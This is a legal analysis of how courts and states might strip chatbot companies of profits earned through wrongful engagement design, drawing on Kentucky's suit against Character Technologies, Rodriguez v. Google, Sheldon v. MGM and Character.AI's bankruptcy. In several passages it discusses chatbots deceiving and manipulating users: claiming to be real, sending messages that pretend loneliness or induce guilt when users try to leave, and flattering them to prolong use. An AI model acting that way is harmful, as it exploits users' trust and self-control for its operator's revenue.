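Kentucky has made the clearest request for a chatbot company's gains, in its lawsuit against Character Technologies. The state wants a permanent injunction, civil penalties and disgorgement of profits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. It accuses the company of telling parents and minors that the service was safe and age-appropriate, and of failing to disclose that its chatbots might claim to be real when talking to children.

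The October and November suits were less than two months old in early December, so most of their effect on the law is still to come. But states have some advantages over users when seeking a company's profits. A state suing under a consumer protection statute doesn't have to show that the company violated the state's own rights, as a private claimant must do for theirs under section 44 of the Restatement. A state's suit also avoids the Canadian court's worry about giving one player the entire gain.

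### Statutes that mention disgorgement

A state can take a company's profits only if the statute it sues under allows that remedy, and courts may read the statute narrowly, as the Supreme Court did with the FTC Act in *AMG*. Florida's consumer protection act doesn't mention disgorgement, but it lets a judge grant equitable relief, which has traditionally included taking a wrongdoer's profits.

Arizona's Consumer Fraud Act more explicitly allows a court to order a company to pay the state any profits, gains or gross receipts it obtained through an unlawful practice. If a deceptive feature brought in $50 million and cost $40 million to run, the company would have to pay $10 million under an order for net profit, but could have to pay all $50 million under an order for gross receipts. The act also applies whether the money came from users or advertisers, which avoids the obstacle in *Korea Supply*,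 where the profits had not come from the plaintiff.

Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots allows a court to order a company to give up money it received in violation of the law and to direct that money to injured consumers. The law covers chatbots that offer therapy or that a reasonable person would think could provide it. It limits companies' ability to sell what users confide or use it to choose advertisements. If a company learned from a user's messages that she was afraid of flying and sold that information to an airline's advertising agency, a court could easily identify the payment as money received in violation of the law.

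The same company could keep that user talking late into the night without breaking those rules. Utah's law therefore authorizes disgorgement, but for violations that only partly overlap with engagement optimization. California's SB 243 and New York's companion chatbot law cover ordinary companion chatbots and require reminders that interrupt long sessions, but they provide for damages or civil penalties instead of disgorgement.

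A legislature could combine these approaches by prohibiting specified techniques for prolonging use and letting courts take the profits from violations. This would solve much of the notice problem, because companies would know which techniques were illegal before they used them. It would not make the profits easier to calculate.

### Which wrong is closest to the profits

The wrongs most closely tied to engagement tend to be the ones courts have defined least. Suppose a companion app earns an extra $10 a year from each user by sending messages that keep people up late. Whether a court could take that $10 depends on which law the messages broke.

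An unfair practice claim connects the company's profit most directly to the wrong. If a court holds that the late-night messages are unfair because they promote compulsive use, the extra $10 is the profit from that wrong, whether or not the company lied or misused anyone's data. The main difficulty is persuading a court to distinguish compulsive use from enthusiastic use. A private user may also be unable to get the money, as under California's unfair competition law. The claim is therefore most promising for a state, particularly one like Nebraska, whose legislature has already identified the features that concern it.

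A claim for privacy intrusion could also support disgorgement. Suppose the app reads a user's messages, learns that she writes most when she fears that a friend will abandon her, and times its own messages to that fear. If it had no right to use her messages that way, its extra $10 depends on a violation of her rights. Courts have been receptive to this kind of argument, as in *Facebook Internet Tracking*, and under the reasoning in *Sripetch* she might be able to recover the $10 without having lost any money. The claim fails if she gave valid permission, which is one reason children's data is so important. Bernard and Hendrix also report that on October 13, private plaintiffs filed a proposed class action against OpenAI over its collection of children's data. But if an app keeps people up late by sending everyone the same cheerful message, without using personal data, privacy law would not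 cover the profit.

Deception is the best-established wrong of the five, but its connection to engagement depends on the lie. If a chatbot says it is a real person who will be lonely when the user leaves, she may believe it and stay for another hour. The company's gain from that hour comes fairly directly from the deception. A false advertising claim that the app is safe for teenagers may instead bring in a customer who would otherwise have stayed away. The company's gain could then be everything it earned from her, including the money from ordinary conversations. The remedy could be very large, but the company could avoid it next time by correcting the advertisement without changing how the chatbot keeps users talking.

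A defective design claim can challenge the messages themselves, but ordinarily only on behalf of people the messages injured. Users who only lost some sleep would probably have no tort claim, even if they produced most of the profit. A company can also be liable for a defective product without knowing that it was wronging anyone. Under the Restatement, it would not ordinarily owe its profits in that case.

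A court that follows *Garcia* might treat some of a chatbot's manner of speaking as design, which would make design claims somewhat more useful. Conway held that Garcia could sue over defects in the app but not over the ideas or expressions within it. However, the design choices she allowed Garcia to challenge included the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, such as stuttering to seem nervous and saying "Uhm". Goldman calls the distinction between design and expression nonsensical, because an app's design is part of its developer's expression. He cites an Illinois case about the game platform Roblox, in which the court wrote that calling the platform addictive "seems like another way of saying" that its features are engaging. A claim based on a chatbot's warm tone would be especially vulnerable to that argument.

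A claim based on a minor's contract has the weakest connection to profits from engagement, although a refund may be the easiest remedy to obtain. The teenager gets back the subscription fee, but the company keeps the extra money from advertisers. The refund is also the same however much the teenager used the app.

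## How courts measure the profit attributable to a wrong

Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan write that a platform's enrichment is "much easier to identify and quantify" than the harm it causes. That was true in the example of Rosa's van, because the warehouse owner earned the whole $5,000 profit with it. If he had instead run the van alongside two trucks of his own and charged customers one price for the whole service, a court would have to decide how much of his profit came from the van. A chatbot company is nearly always in the second position, because people pay for the whole product and the wrong would involve only part of it.

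### Who has to prove what

Courts usually start by requiring the claimant to prove how much of the defendant's revenue is causally connected to the wrong. The defendant then proves the costs it wants to subtract. If lawful causes also contributed to the profit, the court apportions it between them and the wrong. The calculation need only be a reasonable approximation.

Under the Copyright Act, the copyright owner has to prove only the infringer's gross revenue. The infringer has to prove its deductible expenses and whatever part of the profit came from something other than the copied work. The Ninth Circuit's *17.36 Copyright—Damages—Defendant’s Profits*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, quotes this provision. The Restatement similarly requires the claimant to produce enough evidence for a reasonable approximation of the gain, and resolves any remaining uncertainty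 against the defendant. The usual justification is that the defendant mixed the wrongful gain with its other money and keeps the financial records.

Some states require claimants to prove more. A Virginia jury awarded the software company Appian $2 billion against a competitor, Pegasystems, for taking its trade secrets. The trial judge had told the jury that Appian had to prove Pegasystems' sales, and Pegasystems had to prove which sales had nothing to do with the secrets (Saul Ewing, 2026). The Supreme Court of Virginia held in *Appian Corporation v. Pegasystems* (2026) that this instruction was wrong, because under Virginia's trade secrets statute the plaintiff keeps the burden of proving causation and damages throughout (Faegre Drinker, *Virginia Supreme Court Affirms Vacating $2 Billion Jury Verdict*, 2026). Appian must retry the case, partly for this reason and partly because the trial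 judge wrongly excluded some evidence (Bloomberg Law, *Virginia Justices Back New Trial in $2 Billion Secrets Case*, 2026).

The burden of proof matters most when neither side can show how much of the profit came from the wrong. Suppose a chatbot company made $100 million from teenagers, an unknown share of it through an unlawful feature. The company could owe the whole $100 million if it has to prove how much came from other sources, but the teenagers could get nothing if they have to prove how much came from the feature.

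Parties also dispute which costs a defendant may deduct. According to a comment to the Restatement quoted by the American Law Institute, a defendant may generally subtract all the marginal costs of producing the revenue in question, meaning the costs it would have avoided by not earning that revenue. A chatbot company could subtract the cost of the computing power used for the extra messages, but probably not the cost of training the underlying model, which it would have trained anyway. According to the same comment, refusing a proper deduction turns the remedy into a punishment.

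Defendants can't deduct expenses that only served the wrong. *Disgorgement Accounting After Liu v. SEC in Securities Enforcement Cases* explains that, under *Liu*, a defendant can deduct legitimate expenses whose value doesn't depend on the fraud, but not excessive salaries. If the entire business resulted from wrongdoing, a court may also refuse to let its owners deduct pay for their own services. This last rule would be hard to apply to a general chatbot that people also use for tasks such as fixing spreadsheets.

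### A fifth of the profits from a film

The leading American case on apportionment is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures Corp.* (1940). The film studio MGM had negotiated to buy the rights to *Dishonored Lady*, a play based on an 1857 Scottish murder trial, for $30,000, but the deal fell through. MGM deliberately copied parts of the play anyway in *Letty Lynton*, a film starring Joan Crawford. The trial court put the film's net profit at $587,604 and awarded all of it to the playwrights.

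On appeal, in the Second Circuit's *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures Corporation* (1939), Judge Learned Hand reduced the playwrights' share of the profits to one fifth. Hand admitted that, strictly speaking, nobody could work out the correct share, because people go to a film for its actors, story, director, costumes and advertising, and these have no common unit of measurement. But he thought it plainly unjust to give the playwrights everything merely because MGM could not calculate its own share with certainty.

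MGM called producers and cinema operators as expert witnesses. All but one attributed between 5% and 12% of the film's receipts to the play, and the other seemed to think it had contributed nothing. Their main reason was that audiences came to see Joan Crawford. Many cinemas had bought the picture simply as "Joan Crawford No. 2". The playwrights called no witnesses to contradict the experts.

Hand still awarded 20%. He wanted a figure that favored the playwrights "in every reasonable chance of error", since MGM had caused the confusion. He also held that a deliberate copier could take credit only for things it had paid for, such as the actors and the scenery. He therefore gave MGM no credit for its reputation, although he thought this was probably the biggest attraction after the stars. The Supreme Court approved the result, saying that the aim was compensation and that awarding profits from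 sources other than the copying would be an unauthorized penalty, even against a deliberate copier.

A court can divide a profit using quite rough evidence and can resolve doubts against the wrongdoer, which is encouraging for chatbot users. But the playwrights could show exactly which scenes MGM had taken. Chatbot users have no equivalent list, because the same model weights may produce both the flattering replies and the correct ones.

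Much of the appeal concerned which costs MGM could deduct, and a case against an AI company would raise similar issues. Hand divided the studio's overhead among its films in proportion to what each had cost to make, because a more expensive film had probably used more of the staff's time. He allowed a deduction for the share of profits that three executives, including Louis B. Mayer, had negotiated for themselves, because that money had never belonged to the company. He rejected a $500,000 charge for scripts that MGM expected to abandon, because it covered losses from earlier years. A chatbot company would likewise have to divide the cost of its data centers and safety staff among its products, and each choice about how to do so would change the measured profit.

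The Supreme Court also quoted a rule from older patent cases that helps defendants. An infringer owes only the advantage it gained by using the invention instead of "other means then open to the public". If an unpatented machine would have worked just as well, the infringer has no profit to give up. Applied to chatbots, the rule would require comparing the company's profit with what it could have earned from the best lawful design, which might have been nearly as much.

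### When the profit is indirect

MGM profited directly, by selling tickets to the film that contained the stolen scenes. A company profits indirectly when it unlawfully uses one thing to sell another. Indirect profits are much harder to claim, as the Ninth Circuit's *Polar Bear Productions, Inc. v. Timex Corporation* (2004) shows.

Timex, the watchmaker, paid $25,000 to sponsor a film about extreme kayaking and got the right to use it in promotions for a year. It kept using the footage after the year was up. Among other things, it made a ten-minute promotional tape, about a third of which came from the film, and played it at trade shows. A jury awarded the film's producer $2.1 million in indirect profits, on the theory that the footage had helped sell watches.

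The appeals court threw out that award because the evidence didn't show that the infringement had caused the profits. A retailer who ordered watches at the trade show might have done so because of the kayaks, or because it ordered from Timex every year. The claimant must connect the infringement to the revenue before the infringer has to separate out the profits that came from other causes. The court did let the producer keep compensation for the license fee, which was much easier to prove than the footage's effect on sales because the producer had quoted a price of $37,500.

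Most profits from engagement are indirect in this sense. A user may renew her subscription four months after a chatbot starts flattering her, perhaps because of the flattery or because the chatbot helped her find an apartment.

### *Rodriguez v. Google*

The most informative recent case, *Rodriguez v. Google LLC* (2026), involves user data and advertising. Judge Richard Seeborg of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had to decide how much Google earned from data it had told people it would not collect.

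Google offered an account setting that, when switched off, appeared to stop it from saving what people did in apps that used its services. Google still collected the data, but in anonymized form. A Google employee had called the setting's wording "very deceptive". In September 2025, a jury found Google liable for two privacy wrongs under California law and awarded the users $425,651,947 in damages. The class covered 98 million users and 174 million devices, according to Reuters' *Google defeats bid for billions of dollars of new penalties*, so the award came to about $4.34 per person. The jury rejected a separate claim under a computer access statute and awarded no punitive damages.

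The users then asked Judge Seeborg to make Google give up another $2.36 billion, which they called a conservative estimate of its net profit from the wrong. The jury had already advised against any disgorgement, but its advice didn't bind him. Before the trial, Google had wanted the judge to decide on disgorgement and the users had wanted the jury to, but they switched positions after the verdict.

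The judge agreed with the users that California courts generally follow the Restatement, and that sections 44 and 51 allow a person whose privacy a company has consciously invaded to claim the net profit. He also held that the users needed only a reasonable approximation of that profit and did not have to trace their data to particular dollars in a Google account. In January 2026, he still refused to award the $2.36 billion, for two separate reasons.

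One reason was that damages were an adequate remedy. A federal court can award an equitable remedy only if legal remedies such as damages are inadequate. The users said the jury's $425 million award was inadequate because Google had made $2.36 billion. Seeborg replied that, by that reasoning, an award above $2.36 billion would have been adequate, and the users had asked the jury for $31.15 billion, over 13 times the profit they now claimed. The jury could have awarded enough but wasn't persuaded, and he would not give the users "a second bite at the apple".

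Oddly, this reasoning means that chatbot users in federal court may do better by claiming only profits than by also claiming a large loss. Seeborg accepted that, under *Facebook Internet Tracking*, someone who concedes they lost nothing can sue for profits. He also distinguished an earlier case in which users had explained from the start that damages could not recover the money a company made from their data. Users with the most serious injuries would find it hardest to give up a claim for damages, because they need the money. State courts follow their own rules on equitable remedies and might decide differently.

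### Why the expert's figure failed

Seeborg's other reason was that the users had not shown how much Google made. Their expert, Lasinski, began with Google's US revenue from three advertising products and estimated the share that came from signed-in people who had switched off the setting. He then tried to isolate the part that depended on their data, which Google used to measure "conversions". A conversion happens when someone who sees an advertisement does what the advertiser wanted, such as downloading an app. After Lasinski removed some accounts outside the class, the revenue came to $4.14 billion, which left $2.36 billion after costs.

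The weak step was the last multiplication, in which Lasinski used a percentage that Google "attributed" to conversion measurement. Google's expert, Langner, testified that this was just the percentage of advertising spending that had led to a conversion. If an advertiser spends $100 and $55 leads to downloads, Google records 55%. But the advertiser has already spent the $55 before Google measures anything. The measurement earns Google money only later and indirectly, when the advertiser sees that the advertisements worked and buys more.

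Seeborg therefore wanted a comparison of what advertisers spent after seeing reports that used the disputed data with what they would have spent without those reports. Suppose an advertiser spent $1,000 with the reports and would have spent $950 without them. Google earned $50 from the data, but a method that multiplies $1,000 by 55% would attribute $550 to the data.

The users never made that comparison. They argued that without conversion tracking, advertisers would have paid less or perhaps nothing. They relied on testimony that losing the data would "cripple" Google Analytics, but that tool measures advertisements, and advertisers can buy them without it. Langner testified that about 80% of advertisers used another company's tracking service. The users answered that those services needed the same data, but a Google witness seemed to think advertisers could switch to one of them. The two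 sides also disagreed about whether some of the figures for 2017 to 2019 covered the United States or the whole world. Seeborg held that this kind of ambiguity counted against the users, because under California law they had to prove the revenue and Google had to prove only the costs.

Seeborg's decision to award no disgorgement was less generous than Hand's award to the playwrights. Google presumably collected the data because it was worth something, so its gain was almost certainly more than zero. But Google still owed $425 million in damages, and Seeborg thought the jury had probably concluded that Google's profit was smaller than that. If he was right about the jury, the damages had already taken away the gain, and a further award would only have punished Google.

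The case also casts some doubt on the claim that gains are easier to quantify than harm. After five years of litigation, and with access to Google's internal accounts, the users' lawyers could not produce a profit figure that the judge accepted. The jury did put a figure on the damages, but that figure may itself have reflected what the data was worth to Google, so the jury was not necessarily measuring something easier to quantify than Google's profit.

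The users had also asked Seeborg to order Google to stop collecting the data and to destroy the models it had built with it. He refused, partly because Google had rewritten its notice to tell people that it can collect data not associated with their account regardless of their settings. Seeborg noted that the change seemed to cost Google very little. If so, Google could have argued that an honest notice would have earned it the same profit, which is the argument Chao wants courts to reject. The comparison Seeborg described is better for users because it is based on what Google would have earned without the data, not with a franker notice.

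In August 2026 Seeborg denied the users' request for a new trial and Google's request for judgment in its favor, according to MLex's *Google, plaintiffs denied judgment, new trial in US app-tracking case* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Refuses To Toss $425M Privacy Verdict Against Google* (2026) notes that he had turned Google down before. Google filed a notice of appeal to the Ninth Circuit on September 21, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026), so the $425 million verdict is not yet final.

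### What an A/B test could show

For a chatbot, the equivalent comparison is between what the company earned with the wrongful feature and what it would have earned from an otherwise identical chatbot without it. A developer that runs A/B tests may already have made a similar comparison. Suppose it gives a million randomly chosen users a warmer model and leaves another million with the old one. Over four weeks, the warmer model brings in $5.40 per user and the old one $5.00. Because users were assigned at random, the two groups should be alike in nearly everything else, so the 8% difference is good evidence of the warmer model's effect on revenue in those four weeks.

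Lasinski had no such test, so he had to work backward from total revenue. An expert in a chatbot case could start from the difference a test measured. But companies run these tests to choose a product, so an expert who uses one to measure a year's profit has to account for several gaps.

Most obviously, the extra revenue may change over time. It may fade as the novelty wears off, or because people delete the app after a month of late-night conversations. If the 8% gain fell steadily to 2% over a year, the average would be 5%. The gain may also grow if late-night conversations become a habit. A four-week test can't show which will happen. Some companies keep a small group of users on the old version for many months, and those records would be much more useful in court.

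The test may also have measured usage rather than profit. Developers often record messages and return visits, which an expert would have to convert into dollars. For subscriptions, the expert would also have to estimate how messages affect renewals, and could make the kind of mistake that Lasinski made.

The test can also overstate the advertising revenue a model adds, because the two groups compete for the same advertisers' budgets. A shoe company with $10,000 to spend this month may spend more of it on the group that sees more advertisements and less on the other. The test would show higher revenue for the warmer model even if the shoe company's total spending had not changed. The model might therefore bring in much less than the test predicted if it were released to everyone.

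The opposite error can arise from shared improvements. If the developer trains its next model on conversations from both groups, everyone benefits from the extra messages that the warmer model produced. The comparison between the groups misses that gain, which would be difficult to price.

New versions also tend to change many things at once. If the warmer model is better at arithmetic too, a court can't determine from a test of the whole version how much revenue came from the warmth. The developer could isolate the effect of the warmth by testing a third version with the better arithmetic and the old manner, but it may never have had a business reason to do so.

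Even a test that perfectly isolated the effect of warmth would count useful and compulsive engagement together. One user might stay twenty minutes longer because the friendlier tone helped her finish a tax form she had been dreading, and another because he felt unable to end the conversation. The data would record the same extra time for both. An expert could estimate how much of the extra use was compulsive from evidence such as whether the messages came after midnight or whether users later said they regretted it, but this evidence would not be conclusive.

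Whether a court has to separate these two users depends on the wrong. If the company built the feature with private messages it had no right to use, it owes the gain from both users, just as MGM owed the gain from its stolen scenes whether or not audiences enjoyed them. If the wrong is an unfair design that promotes compulsive use, only the second user's twenty minutes should count. The gain may therefore be easier to measure in a claim based on misused data, though such a claim covers fewer designs.

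The burden of proof affects which records companies create and keep. A company that expects claimants to bear every uncertainty has a reason not to test how a feature affects revenue, or not to keep the results. If the company has to separate the lawful profit from the unlawful, as in *Sheldon*, it needs careful tests to avoid losing all of it. But those tests may also prove that its managers knew what they were doing, which would expose it to disgorgement, so it might reasonably decide not to run them.

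### Two estimates from outside the companies

Researchers without access to company records have estimated related quantities. The two best-known estimates give some sense of scale, but neither measures attributable profit.

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tried to measure how much social media use people would prefer to avoid. They paid some smartphone users to cut back for a time and let others set limits on their own future use. People who had been paid kept using social media less after the payments stopped, which suggests that their use was partly habit. People who could set limits did so and cut back considerably, which suggests that they otherwise had trouble controlling their use. Allcott and colleagues put these results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

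The 31% estimate is a poor measure of how much of a platform's advertising revenue is unjust, because it covers all use caused by self-control problems, while a court would want only the part that a particular wrongful design added. People would have some self-control problems with any enjoyable app, however its maker designed it. The estimate also measures time, and the share of revenue may differ because a platform may earn more from an advertisement at noon than from one at 2 a.m. For chatbots, which differ from social media, the percentage might be much higher or lower. A court might find the method more useful than the number. For example, if users of a warmer chatbot set tighter limits on themselves than users of the old one, that would be evidence of compulsion that an ordinary A/B test does not provide.

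The other estimate comes from a 2023 study by Amanda Raffoul and colleagues, who combined public surveys with market research. They estimated that six platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, earned nearly $11 billion in 2022 from advertising to American users under 18. About $2.1 billion of that came from children aged 12 and under.

This figure is revenue, so a court would still have to subtract costs. It also covers all the time young people spent on the platforms, including time they would have spent there under the plainest possible design. The figure could still help with a claim in which the wrong covers the company's whole relationship with the user, such as collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The claimant could present the revenue from those children, and the company would then have to prove its deductions. For a claim about engagement,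 the figure would be closer to Lasinski's starting point than to his conclusion.

### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot company would bring in $1,000 million in revenue a year with its existing model. It instead releases a version tuned for engagement and brings in $1,080 million. The longer conversations add $30 million in costs, mostly for computing, so the extra $80 million in revenue raises profit by $50 million.

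The new version includes lawful changes, such as faster replies, and wrongful ones, such as messages that pretend to be from a lonely person when the user tries to leave. If the evidence shows that the wrongful features produced 60% of the $50 million in extra profit, the attributable profit is $30 million.

Each of those figures is open to argument. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Calculation, in millions of dollars | Attributable profit |
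|---|---|---|
| None | (80 − 30) × 60% | $30 million |
| Revenue rises by 5%, not 8% | (50 − 30) × 60% | $12 million |
| Revenue rises by 11% | (110 − 30) × 60% | $48 million |
| Extra costs are $50 million | (80 − 50) × 60% | $18 million |
| The court allows no deductions | 80 × 60% | $48 million |
| The company also deducts $37 million of earlier training costs | (80 − 30 − 37) × 60% | $7.8 million |
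| Wrongful features caused 30% of the extra profit | (80 − 30) × 30% | $15 million |
| Wrongful features caused 90% of it | (80 − 30) × 90% | $45 million |

The estimate of revenue needs particular care. If the gain was 5% instead of 8%, revenue rose by three eighths less than the expert thought, but the award falls by three fifths, because the costs stay the same. At 3% the extra revenue only covers the extra costs, and the company owes nothing, although users may have lost just as much sleep. (A company that loses money on its whole business raises a separate problem.)

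The $37 million in training costs is a deduction the company would probably try to claim. Suppose it spent $500 million training the general model. The extra $80 million is about 7.4% of its new revenue, so it might ask to deduct 7.4% of the training costs. Under the Restatement's marginal cost rule, a court should refuse, since the company would have spent the $500 million anyway. But the company could cite Hand's decision to let MGM charge a share of its overhead to *Letty Lynton*.

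Applying 60% to the profit also assumes that the wrongful features caused 60% of the costs, which may not be true. Suppose those features brought in $48 million, which is 60% of the extra revenue. If they cost $5 million to run, their profit was $43 million, but if they cost $25 million, it was $23 million. This matters in practice because messages that keep people talking for hours could easily use more computing than faster replies do.

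A company might also try to deduct the profit from its lawful improvements twice. Suppose a third group in its A/B test received only the faster replies, and the results imply that this version would have raised annual profit by $20 million. Subtracting that from $50 million gives $30 million, the same answer as before, because the subtraction already removes the profit from the faster replies. If the company then asked for another 40% off, leaving $18 million, it would be deducting that profit again.

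Finally, suppose the experts agree on everything except the share, which they put between 50% and 70%. A judge who followed Hand would choose at least 70% and order the company to pay $35 million or more. A judge who made the users prove each dollar might stop at 50%, or $25 million. If the only evidence were an expert's misreading of a percentage, that judge might award nothing.

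## What can be taken from a company that loses money or goes bankrupt

Kentucky has asked a court to make Character Technologies give up its profits, but the company may have none. It filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and its chief executive, Colin Adams, swore that it had struggled with profitability "at all times", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). A court may find that such a company has no net profit to award, and, separately, the company may not have the money to pay an award. A developer can run at a loss and still have plenty of cash, so for the largest companies the only difficulty may be measuring profit.

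### An app that cost more to run than it earned

In August 2026 Character A.I. brought in $5.3 million, about half from subscriptions and half from advertising, according to Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026). The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Bot Mutiny, relying on reporting by the news site 404 Media, puts Character A.I.'s computing costs for January through August at $56.1 million, or about $7 million a month. The app had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of two hours a day on it. The average user therefore brought in about 44 cents a month and cost about 58 cents in computing.

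The company told the court that its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it unable to continue in its present form. Rijo reports that lawsuits and regulators had also driven away investors. The company had tried to save money by cutting staff, renting cheaper chips and tuning models that others had released instead of developing its own.

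Larger developers can run at a loss for much longer. As 404 Media's Jason Koebler points out, OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly raised new money, and Google and Meta can pay for AI with their advertising revenue. OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion. Its revenue has since grown more than tenfold, but that doesn't show whether it now makes a profit.

### The profit from one feature

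A company that loses money overall can still gain from a wrong. The Supreme Court accepted this in the 1870s in *City of Elizabeth v. American Nicholson Pavement Company*, after a contractor laid a patented type of wooden pavement without permission. The city that bought the pavement owed nothing, because it had made no profit from it. But the Court explained that a patent owner can claim the profit from an invention, such as a saving in costs, even if the infringer's business as a whole made none. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company that lost $100 million but would have lost $130 million without a wrongful feature gained $30 million from it.

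Under the usual rules on deductions, the company could subtract the cost of the extra computing from that gain, but not general training costs or its losses on other products. A conscious wrongdoer ordinarily could not subtract money it spent directly on the wrong either, which probably includes the cost of tuning a model to make users feel guilty about leaving.

A claimant might go further and argue that the money spent on computing to generate those guilt-inducing messages was also spent on committing the wrong. The company would answer that this was an ordinary running cost.

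That dispute could decide a case against Character Technologies. Suppose a wrongful feature brought in $500,000 a month in advertising revenue but used $700,000 of the company's $7 million in monthly computing, losing $200,000. The company would owe nothing if it could deduct the computing costs, and $500,000 a month if it couldn't. A statute that reaches gross receipts, like Arizona's, avoids the issue.

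### Benefits that don't depend on profit

The most useful rule for claimants is probably the minimum in section 51. A wrongdoer owes at least the market value of what it took, which may be a reasonable license fee. The warehouse owner who used Rosa's van would owe her about $1,200 in rent even if his deliveries had lost money, and he couldn't deduct his fuel. Likewise, a chatbot company that used private conversations without permission would owe a fee for them and couldn't deduct the cost of training or computing.

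But the fee might be tiny. The winning bid for Character A.I. in December's bankruptcy auction was a little over $32 million, or less than $2 for each of its roughly 21 million US accounts, and that price also covered the brand, the app and the models. A license fee also suits a claim about data much better than a claim about design, because there is no market for permission to keep users awake.

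A court could instead measure the costs a company avoided. In the 1946 egg-washing case, the company's gain was the wages it would otherwise have paid people to wash eggs by hand. Appeals courts have reached different results in recent trade secret cases. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld a $140 million award against Tata Consultancy Services, based on the development costs it had avoided by using confidential information from Epic Systems, a medical software company. In *Syntel v. TriZetto* in 2023, another appeals court threw out an award of about $285 million for avoided costs, partly because the secrets had kept their value to their owner.

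A chatbot company could cite *Syntel* in its defense, since users' conversations usually keep whatever value they had to the users. If the company saved $4 million by skipping tests for emotional dependence, users would also have to show that it had a duty to them to run those tests. The company could subtract what it spent on a cheaper substitute for the tests, but not its general training costs.

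Gordon-Tapiero would also count a rise in the company's value. Insider trading law offers some support for this. In *SEC v. Shapiro* (1974), an appeals court made a defendant give up gains on shares he had not yet sold. But a higher share price mostly benefits a company's investors, and the company gains only when it sells new shares. The amount would also depend heavily on the date. Investors valued Character Technologies at $1 billion in 2023, and bidders offered about $52 million for its main assets in 2026. A court using either figure would have no reason to deduct training and computing costs, because investors and bidders already take expected costs into account.

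### The $2.7 billion from Google

Character A.I. made some people rich even though it didn't cover its computing bills. In August 2024 the company announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a non-exclusive license to its language model, according to allegations summarized by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia*. As part of the deal, Google rehired the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and hired several key employees. The Wall Street Journal reported that Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars from his stake.

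If the model was trained on conversations that the company had no right to use, users could argue that part of the license fee came from that misuse. Even 1% of the fee would be $27 million, or about five months of the app's revenue at its peak. The company would reply that Google had paid for the technology and the founders, and the price isn't broken down between those and the users' data.

Character.AI had only $59.4 million in cash when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Rijo's *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (2026). Claimants who want a share of the $2.7 billion would therefore have to pursue the people who received it. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies* already names both founders as defendants.

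Founders who personally helped commit a wrong can be liable for it, though under *Liu* each wrongdoer generally owes only his own gains. Founders who merely owned shares are much safer. Florida law treats a company and its shareholder as one only if the plaintiff shows that the shareholder dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that he used it fraudulently or improperly, and that this caused the injury. Outside investors who sold their shares are even safer, because they gave up something of value and may not have known about the wrong.

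Creditors can also try to recover money that a company paid out before it failed, if it received less than fair value in return and was left unable to pay its debts. Federal bankruptcy law covers payments made in the two years before the filing, which misses the announcement of the Google deal by ten weeks. State law often allows four years. But creditors would have to show that a company was in financial trouble just after making a $2.7 billion deal, and the law exempts many payments for shares.

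### Who gets paid first

Character Technologies had more than $50 million in debt when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The auction could add nearly $45 million to the company's cash. That total combines Disney's $20 million bid with the $24.7 million cash part of the winning bid for the app, reported in The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Ordinary creditors may therefore recover a fair share of what they are owed, even after months of losses and legal fees, unless courts also recognize large claims by users, families or states.

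In bankruptcy, lenders with collateral are paid first, out of that collateral. The costs of the bankruptcy and a few favored claims, such as recent wages, come next. Ordinary creditors share what remains in proportion to their claims, and shareholders come last. A private claim for restitution or disgorgement usually ranks with those of ordinary creditors, such as unpaid suppliers, however badly the company behaved.

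A constructive trust can put a claimant ahead of other creditors. It is a court's declaration that particular property held by the company belongs to the claimant, so creditors have no right to share it. The claimant has to trace her property into something the company still owns, which is hard with $9.99 that went into a general account two years ago. Courts also disagree about when to allow such trusts in bankruptcy. In *In re Omegas Group* (1994), a federal appeals court refused to recognize one that no court had imposed before the bankruptcy. The appeals court that covers Delaware, where Character Technologies filed, has been more open to them if the claimant can trace the money. But under the Restatement, a trust that would take money from innocent creditors generally covers only the claimant's loss, not the wrongdoer's extra profit.

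In a liquidation under chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code, penalties rank behind ordinary creditors' claims unless they compensate for an actual financial loss. Character Technologies chose chapter 11, which lets a company reorganize or sell itself under court supervision and doesn't apply that ranking directly. Still, a creditor who objects to a chapter 11 plan must generally receive at least what chapter 7 would have paid.

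Disgorgement could rank as low as a penalty in bankruptcy, because other creditors could argue that an award to users who lost nothing compensates nobody. *Sripetch* allows disgorgement without a loss, but it would not settle that argument, because the ranking of penalties depends on whether there was a loss.

Suppose a failed company has $60 million left for ordinary creditors. Suppliers claim $60 million, injured families claim $30 million, and a group of users has a $30 million disgorgement award.

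| Treatment of the users' award | Users receive | Suppliers and families receive |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claim | $15 million | 50 cents on the dollar |
| Penalty, paid after ordinary claims | Nothing | 67 cents on the dollar |
| Trust over $12 million, ordinary claim for the rest | $20 million | 44 cents on the dollar |

Every extra dollar an insolvent company pays its users reduces what suppliers and injured families can recover. Shareholders lose nothing more, because their shares are already worthless. Disgorgement from an insolvent company therefore takes little of the gain from those who profited.

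Several families settled with Character Technologies earlier in 2026, as Harrison Dupré reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). Any unpaid settlement money would ordinarily rank equally with suppliers' bills, as would a new injury claim. The company says its users are not creditors, according to Rijo's *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (2026). But a subscriber may have a small priority claim for service she paid for and never received. If the app shut down ten days into a 30-day month, she could claim $6.66 of her $9.99 fee.

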